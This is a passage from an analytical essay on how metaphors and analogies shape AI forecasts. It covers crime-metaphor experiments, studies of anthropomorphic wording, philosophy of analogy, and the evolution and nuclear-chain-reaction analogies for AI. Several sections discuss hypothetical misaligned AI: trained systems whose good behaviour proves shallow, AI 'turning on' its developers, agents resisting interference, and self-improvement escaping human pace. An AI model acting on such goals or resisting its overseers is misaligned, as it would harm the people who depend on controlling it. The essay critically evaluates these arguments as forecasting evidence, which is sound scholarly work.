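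Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Steen and colleagues had wrongly scored one policy, a proposal for neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people in the earlier research had rated it 59 on average, but a new group in 2014 rated it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform and pooled the relevant part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own. In the combined data, 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers put an enforcement policy first.

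This reanalysis is weaker than it looks. Under the old scoring, the same pooled data show a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction, so the conclusion depends on how one counts a single ambiguous policy. Even under the new scoring, a simple test of 34.0% against 29.6% gives a *p*-value of about 0.16, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Thibodeau and Boroditsky got a *p*-value of 0.041 from a more complicated model selected by an algorithm, but that value is for the effect on women, and the model's estimated effect on men is almost zero.

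Their other new experiment is better evidence because they left out the ambiguous policy. When 521 people chose between more street patrols and education reform, 61.0% of people who read the beast metaphor chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. The effect size was 0.09, about half that of the 2011 experiment. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky stressed that the metaphors made a bigger difference (18 to 22 percentage points) than political party did (8 to 9 points). In the new experiment, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 22 points, nearly three times the gap between the metaphors.

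Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 students and graduates and reported a successful replication, with a *p*-value of 0.034. That figure comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and the usual two-tailed test would double it to 0.068. The analysis also excluded the 30 people who proposed reform and enforcement equally. When Christmann and Göhring included them, as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant. Together, the crime experiments suggest that a one-word metaphor has a small effect on some people's answers, or possibly none.

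The beast and virus experiments cover only crime, and they mostly test the effect of swapping one word. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, a meta-analysis of experiments on political persuasion, distinguish metaphors that consist of particular words from those that consist of an underlying concept. The same distinction applies to forecasts. Someone who mentions a "runaway loop" in passing is using only the words, while someone who works out how fast each turn of the loop would go is using the concept.

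Experimenters may also have picked mild metaphors. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, compared experiments with the work of discourse analysts, who examine political language critically. The metaphors that discourse analysts study are typically more negative and more extreme. Such metaphors might have larger effects than "beast" and "virus", but testing that requires an experiment, because real speeches have no control group.

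### Human-like words and warnings about AI

Many critics object to describing AI systems with words normally used for people, such as "think" and "decide", because they believe the wording changes what people expect of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Each person answered questions about AI, read one of five randomly assigned packets containing seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles, and answered questions again.

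| Packet | Example of the wording | People analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | Nobody understands "how they think" | 175 |
| Language models, plain | Nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them" | 162 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | "Smart engines" which "make predictions" | 191 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | Algorithms that "companies use to make predictions" | 190 |
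| Doomsday | AI may soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons" | 97 |

To measure the effect of the wording, Hou and colleagues took the average change in answers among people who read the human-like version and subtracted the average change among those who read the plain version:

Effect = (after − before, human-like) − (after − before, plain)

This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a change in the questions between the two surveys.

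An ordinary significance test can't distinguish evidence that the wording has no effect from a lack of evidence either way. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₁₀ = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none

The inverse, BF₀₁, measures support for no effect. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, and one between 1/3 and 3 is weak or inconclusive. Readers can multiply the factor by the odds they gave the hypothesis beforehand to get their updated odds. For someone who thought an effect and no effect equally likely, a BF₀₁ of 4 makes the odds of no effect 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The Bayes factor depends on how large an effect one expects if there is one, so Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis with narrower and wider assumptions about its size and got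 similar results.

With both technologies pooled, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The outcomes included who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans will lose control of it and whether it is good for society. Two questions came close to forecasts by asking whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. The evidence favoured no effect for doctors and was inconclusive for teachers. Among people who read about language models, there was weak evidence of an effect on the teacher question, but one weak result among so many comparisons is not surprising.

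These results count against the claim in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that human-like phrases strongly influence expectations, at least within a single session. "Beast" and "virus" each suggest a remedy, but someone who reads that a language model "thinks" may take it as an ordinary way of talking about computers. The plain packets also couldn't undo years of reading about "artificial intelligence", which is itself a human-like phrase. Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure might have an effect that wouldn't show up in one session.

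The Doomsday packet contained several pages of unedited excerpts from three articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and was meant to check whether a single reading could change people's answers at all. It clearly shifted only two outcomes: people thought less well of AI's effect on society (BF₁₀ = 147,324) and had less confidence in safety testing (BF₁₀ = 36.87). The evidence favoured no change in their views on AI replacing human workers, and was inconclusive about any change in their views on humans losing control.

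The result on safety testing is less secure than its Bayes factor suggests, because Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and the second survey used different questions about testing. The question about society was the same in both surveys, and its Bayes factor is far larger. The packet also mixed argument with analogy, as its comparison with nuclear weapons shows, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the analogy from that of the warnings around it.

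FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) has the same difficulty. FrameWorks, an American organisation that advises campaigners on presenting social issues, tested messages about AI on 7,867 adults. The surveys ended in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Some messages described AI as an "echo" of society's biases. People who read a basic version agreed that biased generative AI causes harm 1.75% more than people who read nothing. When the message added that AI echoes the interests of the powerful, the difference was 6.50%.

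Both messages used the echo metaphor, so most of the larger difference must come from the added claim about power. The metaphor may not have caused even the 1.75% difference, because the message also defined AI and said directly that it causes "real harm". Another message, which described AI as amplifying bias, raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 3.57% and lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by 3.99%, again compared with people who read nothing. To isolate the metaphor's effect, FrameWorks would have to compare people who read about an echo with people who read the same message in plain words. It published only the results that support its recommendations, so it may have left out metaphors that had no effect.

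### Metaphors that express a belief

In all of these experiments the researchers chose the metaphor. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng and colleagues instead asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They collected 11,790 usable answers from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most into 20 groups. The most common were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. Only 57 people called AI a thief. They also used software to score how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and warmth rose by 41%.

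After giving their metaphor, people were asked how much they trusted AI and whether they intended to use it. Those who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Cheng and colleagues write that the metaphors and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness "strongly predict" trust. Their model explains 21% of the variation in trust, but age, sex, ethnicity, the date and experience with AI tools alone explained 12%. The type of metaphor added 3 percentage points, and the scores added another 6.

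A metaphor can predict trust in this statistical sense without causing it. Suppose an illustrator finds that an AI company has trained a model on her drawings without asking. She stops trusting AI, and when a survey asks for a metaphor, she writes "thief". The metaphor reflects her distrust but didn't cause it. Someone else might read the word in a newspaper and begin to distrust AI because of it. Both would give the same answers, so researchers couldn't tell the two cases apart from the survey. The order of the questions may also have strengthened the link, since people who have just written "thief" may feel some pressure to report distrust for consistency.

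Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes, and suggest following the same people over time. They describe the crime research less carefully. They write that the virus metaphor led people to prefer rehabilitation to punishment, but in the original experiment, most of the students who read about a virus still proposed enforcement.

Listeners can still learn something about a speaker from a metaphor that expresses a belief, as Listgarten's microscope probably does. If ten experts chose the same metaphor, that would be evidence of what they believe, and how much weight that evidence deserves would depend on their reasons.

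### From the public to the experts

The people in these studies were students, paid online participants and members of survey panels, not experts on AI. There is some reason to think that metaphors would influence experts less. In the 2011 crime experiments, 63% of the answers from Democrats and independents matched the metaphor they had read, compared with 49% of those from Republicans, which is about the share expected if the metaphor had no effect. Republicans also favoured enforcement more, so perhaps metaphors have less influence on people with firm opinions, but the experiments included only 85 Republicans. Steen and colleagues suggest that metaphors may matter only when readers need them to understand the subject, and AI researchers don't need to hear that a language model "thinks" to understand it. But they have used such words every day for years, and none of these experiments measured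 the effect of that.

An experiment could test whether metaphors change forecasters' beliefs or mainly express them. Researchers would first ask forecasters for a probability, for instance that AI will do most scientific research by 2040. They would then give everyone the same facts, with a metaphor for half the group and in plain words for the rest, and ask again. If the metaphor changes beliefs, the two halves' answers should diverge. If forecasters mainly use metaphors to express beliefs they already hold, the two halves' answers should stay similar, but the metaphors that people choose for themselves should match their first answers.

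With a yes-or-no question, such an experiment would need about 970 forecasters for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, the size found in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's last crime experiment. Asking forecasters for probabilities before and after they read the metaphor should reduce that number, because their first answers account for much of the disagreement that would otherwise hide a small effect.

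## What makes an argument from analogy strong or weak

A comparison can sway a forecaster without being a good reason for the forecast. To see what reason it gives, one can write it out as an argument. Take the "stochastic parrot", a well-known description of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) as programs that stitch together pieces of text without reference to meaning. Someone who uses the phrase to predict that these models will stay limited is arguing roughly as follows:

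1. Language models are like parrots, because both imitate language they have met.
2. Parrots never do anything more with language than imitate it.
3. So language models never will either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy. The premises are that two things are alike in some known respects and that one of them has a further feature. The conclusion is that the other has it too, though this doesn't follow with certainty. Good and bad arguments share this form, so a critic has to look at what the premises are about to tell them apart.

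### Similarities and causes

The philosopher Paul Bartha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects the rule that support for an analogy's conclusion rises with the number of similarities and falls with the number of differences. Such a rule could be derived from the view of the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless it is known to be irrelevant. Bartha's counterexample compares swans of the same colour with lines of the same length. The two relations are logically alike. For example, in both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that lines of the same length do too.

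In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed writing an analogy as a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. Here is an argument for life on other planets that Thomas Reid made in 1785, applied to Mars:

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| Has a moon | Has moons |
| Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis |
| Is subject to gravity | Is subject to gravity |
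| Supports life | May support life |

Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the two entries in a row. Vertical relations connect the entries within a column, such as any link between having a moon and supporting life. Reid had plenty of horizontal matches but no evidence that any of the shared features produces life. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, and she rejected an analogy if the target was known to lack something essential to the cause. She also required observable similarities between source and target, which is too strict because it would rule out the comparison between gravity and electrical attraction, which are similar mainly in that their equations have the same form.

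A shared feature can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more closely today. But cold makes it harder for life to exist, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, even though ancient Mars was less like Antarctica. This is a problem for using Gentner's systematicity principle as a standard for good arguments.

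Bartha's own account starts from the vertical relation and sets two conditions. The source must contain a clear link between the features it shares with the target and the feature in question, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target. The link may be a cause, but it can also be a proof or a strong correlation. One of his examples comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. One proof for rectangles uses the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal:

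*ab* ≤ ((*a* + *b*)/2)²

Here *a* and *b* are the sides, which add up to half the perimeter. To see whether the conclusion carries over, a mathematician would check whether this fact holds only for two numbers. It also holds for three. A box with sides *a*, *b* and *c* has faces of area *ab*, *bc* and *ca*. These add up to half the surface area, and their product is the square of the volume:

(*abc*)² = (*ab*)(*bc*)(*ca*) ≤ ((*ab* + *bc* + *ca*)/3)³

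The volume is therefore largest when the three faces have equal areas, which makes the box a cube. The many differences between rectangles and boxes don't matter, because none of them interferes with the proof.

The philosopher of science John Norton doubts that any general account can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that facts about the subject justify each inference, and that these facts differ from case to case. In 1610 Galileo reported that points of light appeared on the dark part of the moon, just beyond the edge of the sunlit part, and grew until they joined it. Mountain peaks on Earth catch the sunrise in the same way, so he concluded that the moon had mountains. According to Norton, this inference depends on the facts that the dark patches were shadows and that sunlight travels in straight lines, and the resemblance to the Earth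 hardly matters. Galileo could instead have compared the moon to a face turning towards a lantern, where the light catches the tip of the nose first. He also used the facts about shadows and sunlight to calculate that the tallest mountain was about four miles high, which he could not have done from the resemblance alone.

Norton also describes analogies that looked strong and failed. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, so physicists concluded that the total amount of heat, like the amount of a fluid, never changes. By the middle of the 19th century, experiments by James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work. Checking the form of the argument more carefully would not have revealed the mistake.

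Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal rule, but objects that people often reason by analogy before anyone knows what fact the two cases share. Some 19th-century physicists compared the light from hydrogen, which contains only certain frequencies, to the sound of a tuning fork, so they looked for frequencies in whole-number ratios. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, which was what they were trying to find out. The idea failed, but Bartha thinks it was reasonable to pursue.

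Like those physicists, AI forecasters often don't know what law, if any, covers both AI and the precedent. Bartha's encyclopedia entry points out that "plausible" can mean either that an idea deserves investigation or that it has some degree of probability. The tuning fork analogy made an idea worth investigating. A forecaster who wants to assign a probability to a conclusion needs something closer to the facts Norton asks for.

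### A test in four questions

These accounts suggest four questions to ask about any analogy for AI, whether the source is a parrot, a nuclear chain reaction, a collapsing star or the printing press:

1. What produces the outcome in the source?
2. Is the same cause, or something that works in the same way, present in AI?
3. How do the two cases differ, and does any difference weaken or block that cause?
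4. Would the conclusion survive if nobody mentioned the source?

The last question comes from Norton's treatment of Galileo, whose argument works without the comparison to the Earth, given the facts about light. If a conclusion holds without the analogy, the forecaster can rely on the argument itself, even if the analogy helped someone find or explain it. Otherwise, the strength of the forecast depends on the answers to the other three questions.

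The analogy between language models and parrots is weak on the question of cause. Parrots presumably can't write essays because their brains are limited, not because they learn by imitation. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives figures for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023). The version with 13 billion adjustable numbers had a loss of 1.97, and the version with 175 billion had a loss of 1.73. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and *e* raised to the power of minus the loss gives a typical probability for the correct piece. That probability was about 14% for the smaller model and 17.7% for the larger, so the larger one was only slightly better at imitation. Yet it got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, compared with 9.2% for the smaller one. How well a model imitates text is therefore a poor guide to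 what else it can do.

Barak distrusts most comparisons for AI because he thinks current systems are fundamentally new. He recommends saying "This aspect of AI is like X" instead of "AI is like X", or limiting the claim to certain systems used in a certain way. He is also cautious about his own earlier argument that training large neural networks resembles human learning more than it resembles statistics. The comparison suggests that networks should benefit greatly from training on easy material before hard material, as schoolchildren do, but as of 2023 he had not seen a convincing demonstration of this.

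### Barnett's critique and the replies

Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argues that people who discuss the dangers of AI should largely stop relying on analogies. He lists ten examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for instance, compared building AI to inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared AI to an engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it is out. Barnett accepts that such analogies can help explain an idea, but he objects that they establish almost nothing about how real AI systems will behave while giving listeners the impression that somebody has a detailed model.

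Barnett also thinks that people choose their analogies selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra repeated a comparison between training AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult, however well you raised it. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. The chimpanzee example shows that a well-raised creature could turn dangerous, but an argument that AI probably will also needs a reason to think that AI resembles the chimpanzee more than the dog.

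It helps to ask what causes the outcome in each case. Chimpanzees can be dangerous because they inherit dispositions that a kind upbringing doesn't remove, whereas golden retrievers are friendly largely because people bred them that way over many generations. The choice of animal therefore depends on whether AI training works more like upbringing or more like breeding, which we can't learn from studying either animal.

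Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that it makes no sense to judge an analogy by its source alone. He argued that future AI will be like aliens in some ways and very unlike them in others, as it will with domesticated animals and today's language models. He would instead judge an analogy by whether the speaker is using it to make a specific point. A physics textbook, for example, can compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, although the two are very different overall. He added that optimists and pessimists about AI both use analogies, sometimes well and sometimes badly, and that Barnett had taken his ten examples out of context.

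Barnett broadly agreed, but thought that people object selectively. In his experience, LessWrong readers push back more when he compares AI to domesticated animals than they would if he compared it to aliens, which nobody has met. Another commenter defended the alien comparison, arguing that it mainly conveys how little anyone knows, while comparing AI to something familiar is more likely to make people overconfident. Barnett replied that "alien" often brings to mind something quite specific, such as a Hollywood species bent on extermination.

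Other replies questioned whether Barnett had a better method. He expects AI systems to grow up inside human society, share many of its concepts and fill roles people have designed for them, and he calls this a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. David Manheim pointed out that "straightforward" is itself a metaphor, and that an explicit analogy at least makes it clear what the argument is. Barnett had said that his description was a picture and not an argument. Manheim's criticism of the forecast is still fair, but it doesn't make the chimpanzee analogy any better as evidence.

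Chris Leong suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining which fits better, or where AI lies between them. This is easy to do and directly addresses the selective choice of analogies. It might also reduce the narrowing that Gick and Holyoak found among students who had read the fortress story.

Another commenter valued analogies because they quickly reveal where people disagree. That only works if someone then states the disagreement. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their critics have no standard argument to respond to. The critics could provide one by writing out their premises as a numbered list.

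### Shifting words and double counting

An argument can fail because a word changes its meaning between one premise and the next. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* examines AI terms that have both a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. In everyday speech, an agent is someone with goals and intentions. An "agentic" AI product is typically a loop that generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. With both meanings available, it is easy to argue:

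1. This product is an agent.
2. Agents have goals of their own and resist anyone who gets in the way.
3. So this product will resist anyone who gets in its way.

The first premise is true in the technical sense of "agent" and the second is believable in the everyday sense, but no single sense makes both obvious. Under the technical definition, the second premise becomes a claim about loops that call a language model, and someone would have to test it on such systems. The conclusion could still be true, but calling the systems "agents" is no reason to believe it.

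Optimists can make the same mistake with "alignment". Engineers often measure it with narrow proxies, such as how well a model's answers match people's recorded preferences, while the public may take it to mean that the AI shares human values. If someone reads that a new model is "better aligned" and therefore predicts that its far more powerful successors will be safe, they have switched from one meaning to the other.

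*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* calls this use of language "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". Speakers benefit from a word's familiar associations and can retreat to the technical definition when challenged, often without intending to mislead anybody. The paper also argues that such words distort public understanding, but this is harder to establish. Hou and colleagues found little sign that human-like wording changed people's views of AI after a single reading. Whether or not the wording changes anyone's views, an argument that depends on two meanings of "agent" is invalid.

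Forecasters can also mistake an illustration for evidence. Suppose someone gives AI a 20% chance of turning on its developers, then hears Cotra's chimpanzee story and becomes more worried. The story's Bayes factor, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds of a claim, is about 1, because Cotra could have told it just as easily whether or not AI will turn out to be dangerous. The forecast should stay at 20%. If the listener treats the story as evidence with a factor of 3, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4 and the probability to 43%. A second such story, treated the same way, would raise it to 69%, though the listener would have learned nothing about AI. The choice of story may reveal what Cotra believes, but someone who already knows her opinion shouldn't count it again.

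Barnett allows that past cases can be evidence when they belong to a reference class. The forecaster then has to search for all the relevant cases, including those that suggest a different conclusion.

### Evolution as a comparison for training

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book behind the If Anyone Builds It website, uses a more serious analogy. He expects that when an AI system's abilities leap forward, the good behaviour it acquired in training will prove shallow. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he compares this to human evolution. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

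1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who passed on more of their genes.
2. Humans nevertheless didn't acquire the goal of passing on their genes, and many use contraception.
3. Training favours AI systems that do what their developers want, much as natural selection favoured those ancestors.
4. So a highly capable AI system will probably not have the goal of doing what its developers want.

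*What produces the outcome in the source?* Natural selection favoured desires, such as the desire for sex, that led to more descendants in the conditions of the time. Contraception later let people satisfy that desire without having children. This outcome has two causes: selection acted on results, which left open which goals people would have, and new circumstances separated what people wanted from what selection had favoured.

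The same cause is largely present in AI. Developers adjust a language model until its outputs score well, rather than writing goals into its code, and more than one set of goals could produce the same scores. The model will also be used in situations that its training didn't cover. However, Quintin Pope, whom Barnett cites, argues that humans are a poor example of a trained system entering a new environment, because people keep learning throughout their lives, and those who grow up in the modern world have gone through a new round of training in it.

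Soares matches evolution to training, but Pope's objection suggests a rival mapping, much as students could match George Bush to either Churchill or Roosevelt. In this mapping, training corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning, and evolution corresponds to the engineers who decide what the system is rewarded for. People mostly come to want things that their brains reward, such as food and company, so the analogy becomes more reassuring about training itself. The main worry is then whether the engineers reward the right things.

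Two differences between natural selection and AI training weaken the argument from evolution, though it is hard to say by how much. First, natural selection had no plan, while developers can choose the training data, test the result and train the system again. For this reason, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers animal breeding a better comparison. Breeding has produced friendly dogs, but also pugs, whose breathing problems nobody wanted. Second, early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that they could have adopted as a goal, whereas language models learn a great deal about what people want from the text they train on.

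Part of the conclusion would survive without the comparison to human evolution, because machine-learning researchers already know that a system can do well on the measure they train it on and badly at the task they care about. Barak calls this a well-established problem with well-understood remedies, such as stopping training early, and doubts that it will prove insurmountable. Studying human evolution is unlikely to show whether those remedies will work on systems more capable than their developers, because that is a question about machine learning.

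The analogy to human evolution does not justify the word "probably" in the conclusion. Evolution shows that selecting for results can produce a mind with other goals, and Barnett accepts it as an illustration of that possibility. But a single case can't show how often this happens, so two forecasters could agree about evolution and still put the risk at 5% and 90%.

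## Nuclear chain reactions as a model of self-improving AI

Forecasters compare a nuclear chain reaction to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which do the same in turn. In both, each round produces what starts the next, so growth depends on how much a round adds and how long it takes. Physicists have equations for chain reactions and used them to predict how the first reactor would behave before they started it, whereas nobody can calculate a probability or a date from the comparison with human evolution.

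### How a chain reaction grows

When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split, which physicists call fission. The split releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape, other materials absorb some, and the rest split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The generation time is the average time between a fission and the ones it causes. Starting from *F*₀ fissions, the number after *n* generations is:

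*F*ₙ = *F*₀ × *k*ⁿ

If *k* is below 1, each chain dies out, but new chains keep starting because a few uranium nuclei always split on their own. Each chain contains an average of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) fissions, which is 100 at *k* = 0.99 and about 1,667 at *k* = 0.9994. The radiation therefore rises and then levels off. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the radiation keeps rising.

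*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how Enrico Fermi's team raised *k* above 1 in December 1942, under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. The team had stacked graphite and uranium in layers, and Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. They then pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. At first the radiation rose and levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. That afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that the radiation would now keep climbing. With *k* at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold.

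When *k* is just above 1, doubling takes about 0.693/(*k* − 1) generations, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. For Fermi's pile, that is 0.693/0.0006, or about 1,155 generations. This takes about two minutes at 0.1 seconds per generation, but would take about one second if each generation lasted a thousandth of a second.

Fermi's reaction was the slower kind because a small minority of neutrons emerge late. Most are prompt neutrons, which emerge at once and, in a pile like his, cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. About 0.65% emerge from the fragments of split nuclei after an average of roughly 13 seconds, which adds 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.08 seconds, to the average generation time. While the reaction needs these late neutrons to keep going, it can't grow much faster than they arrive. Above a *k* of about 1.0065, it no longer needs them. At *k* = 1.01, the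 prompt neutrons alone give a factor of about 1.0034 per generation, so an increase in *k* of less than 1% would have cut the doubling time of Fermi's reaction from two minutes to about a fifth of a second.

### From Good's argument to the reactor

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" is older than the comparison with a reactor. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", leaving people far behind. Good made this argument without mentioning uranium or relying on the reactor comparison.

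However, Good's premises imply only that each machine can design a better one, not how much better it will be or how long the work will take. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, ability keeps rising forever, but the total gain never exceeds two units. Predicting an explosion therefore requires a further premise about the size of the improvements.

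Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, used the first nuclear reactor as an example in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson to show that a repetitive process can still produce a sudden change. Someone who had watched 56 layers of uranium get warm might have assumed that 57 would behave much the same. But the reaction dies out when *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, is 0.9994, and grows exponentially when *k* is 1.0006. The reactor is a sound counterexample to the assumption that small changes always have small effects.

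Yudkowsky called the analogy to self-improving AI "inexact" because a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code over and over. Each round needs a new idea, and there is no common unit for counting ideas. He thought that someone who looked at the process broadly enough could still ask, "What is the AI's average neutron multiplication factor?"

Tyrrell, one of Yudkowsky's readers, doubted that the Fermi story established anything Hanson would dispute, and pointed out that Fermi was the one with a powerful model and a precise prediction. Another reader replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, but conceded that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a model to quantify his own forecast.

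Yudkowsky later co-wrote the book behind the If Anyone Builds It website, where *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* uses the same reactor to make a different argument. It points out that the pile had no concrete containment building and that school dropouts stacked the bricks. The pile was safe because Fermi understood the reaction, and the page argues that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. This argument relies on a difference between AI and the reactor, so it doesn't require AI to have anything like a *k* of 1.

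The page also answers the objection that every such process eventually hits a limit, using the example of a bullet, which has a maximum speed but still pierces skin. This is a good reply to anyone who infers safety from the mere existence of a limit. But a character in the page's imagined dialogue goes further and argues that mathematical models of self-reinforcing processes tend to explode if someone pushes them far enough. Some never explode, no matter how many rounds they run, such as the loop whose shrinking steps add up to at most two units.

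Others now use the nuclear vocabulary without giving numbers. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes AI's "criticality" as the point at which a model can train a stronger successor without humans. That successor then builds a stronger one still, and Tang adds that "once lit, it does not stop". A nuclear chain reaction can be stopped, however, and Fermi shut down his pile after 28 minutes.

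| Reactor | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|
| A fission | An improvement to an AI system |
| The neutrons it releases | The extra research that the improved system can do |
| Multiplication factor | Average number of further improvements each improvement leads to |
| Generation time | Time from one improvement to the ones it leads to |
| Late neutrons | Research steps that have to wait for people |
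| Control rods | Limits on computing power, or deliberate restraint |

On this mapping, Tang's moment corresponds to the point at which the reaction no longer needs its delayed neutrons, which comes after criticality. Self-improvement could be self-sustaining while people still do part of the work, but it would go at their pace. It could also die out with no people involved, if each improvement led on average to fewer than one more.

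### The metaphor becomes a model

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the mathematics without relying on the reactor, although he takes the term "generation time" from population growth, epidemics and nuclear physics. He starts with an equation that economists often use:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

Here *A* is some measure of AI capability and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising. The constant *k* sets the overall speed and is not the multiplication factor. The exponent *r* determines how much a more capable system speeds up progress. Doubling capability doubles the rate of progress if *r* is 1 and quadruples it if *r* is 2.

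Suppose capability starts at 1 and *k* is 0.25, with time in years. The table shows how many years capability takes to double once, twice and three times.

| *r* | Reaches 2 | Reaches 4 | Reaches 8 | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 28.0 | Linear |
| ½ | 3.3 | 8.0 | 14.6 | Quadratic |
| 1 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.3 | Exponential |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | Singular |

With *r* at 2, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes half a year. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so capability would pass every finite level before the end of year 4. This pattern, called singular growth, occurs for any *r* above 1, because each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, and the times add up to a finite total. The date is very sensitive to *r*. If the first doubling still takes two years but *r* is 1.1,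 each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and the total is about 30 years. If *r* is 0.9, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so capability keeps growing but is still finite at any given date.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to become infinitely capable. If the equation has a singularity at some date, factors it leaves out must limit growth by then, but it could still describe much of the rise correctly.

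His main objection to the equation is that it treats feedback as continuous. A better AI system can't contribute to further improvement until somebody has built it, so capability rises in steps. Suppose each round adds *A*² to capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. Under the corresponding continuous equation, capability would become infinite in the time one round takes, when the stepped process has only reached 2. Stepped growth soon becomes enormous, but if each round takes a fixed time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't become infinite by any date.

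Singular growth becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, the total time still grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If each round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and growth is singular even if each round adds only 1 to capability. Ord concludes that singular growth has more to do with shortening the rounds than with getting more out of each one.

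The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. Computing speeds double every two years, so if AI researchers running on those computers took over improving them, the first doubling would take two years. The researchers would then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the next in half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, so the doublings would end at year 4. The table's last row has the same dates, but in Solomonoff's example they come from shorter rounds.

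The series assumes that doubling times can keep shrinking without limit. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes, the same as a doubling in Fermi's pile. No one can design, make and install a new generation of chips in two minutes. If no doubling could take less than three months, capability would reach 16 times its starting level after three and three-quarter years, then grow 16-fold every year. There would be no singularity, but people would have very little time to adapt.

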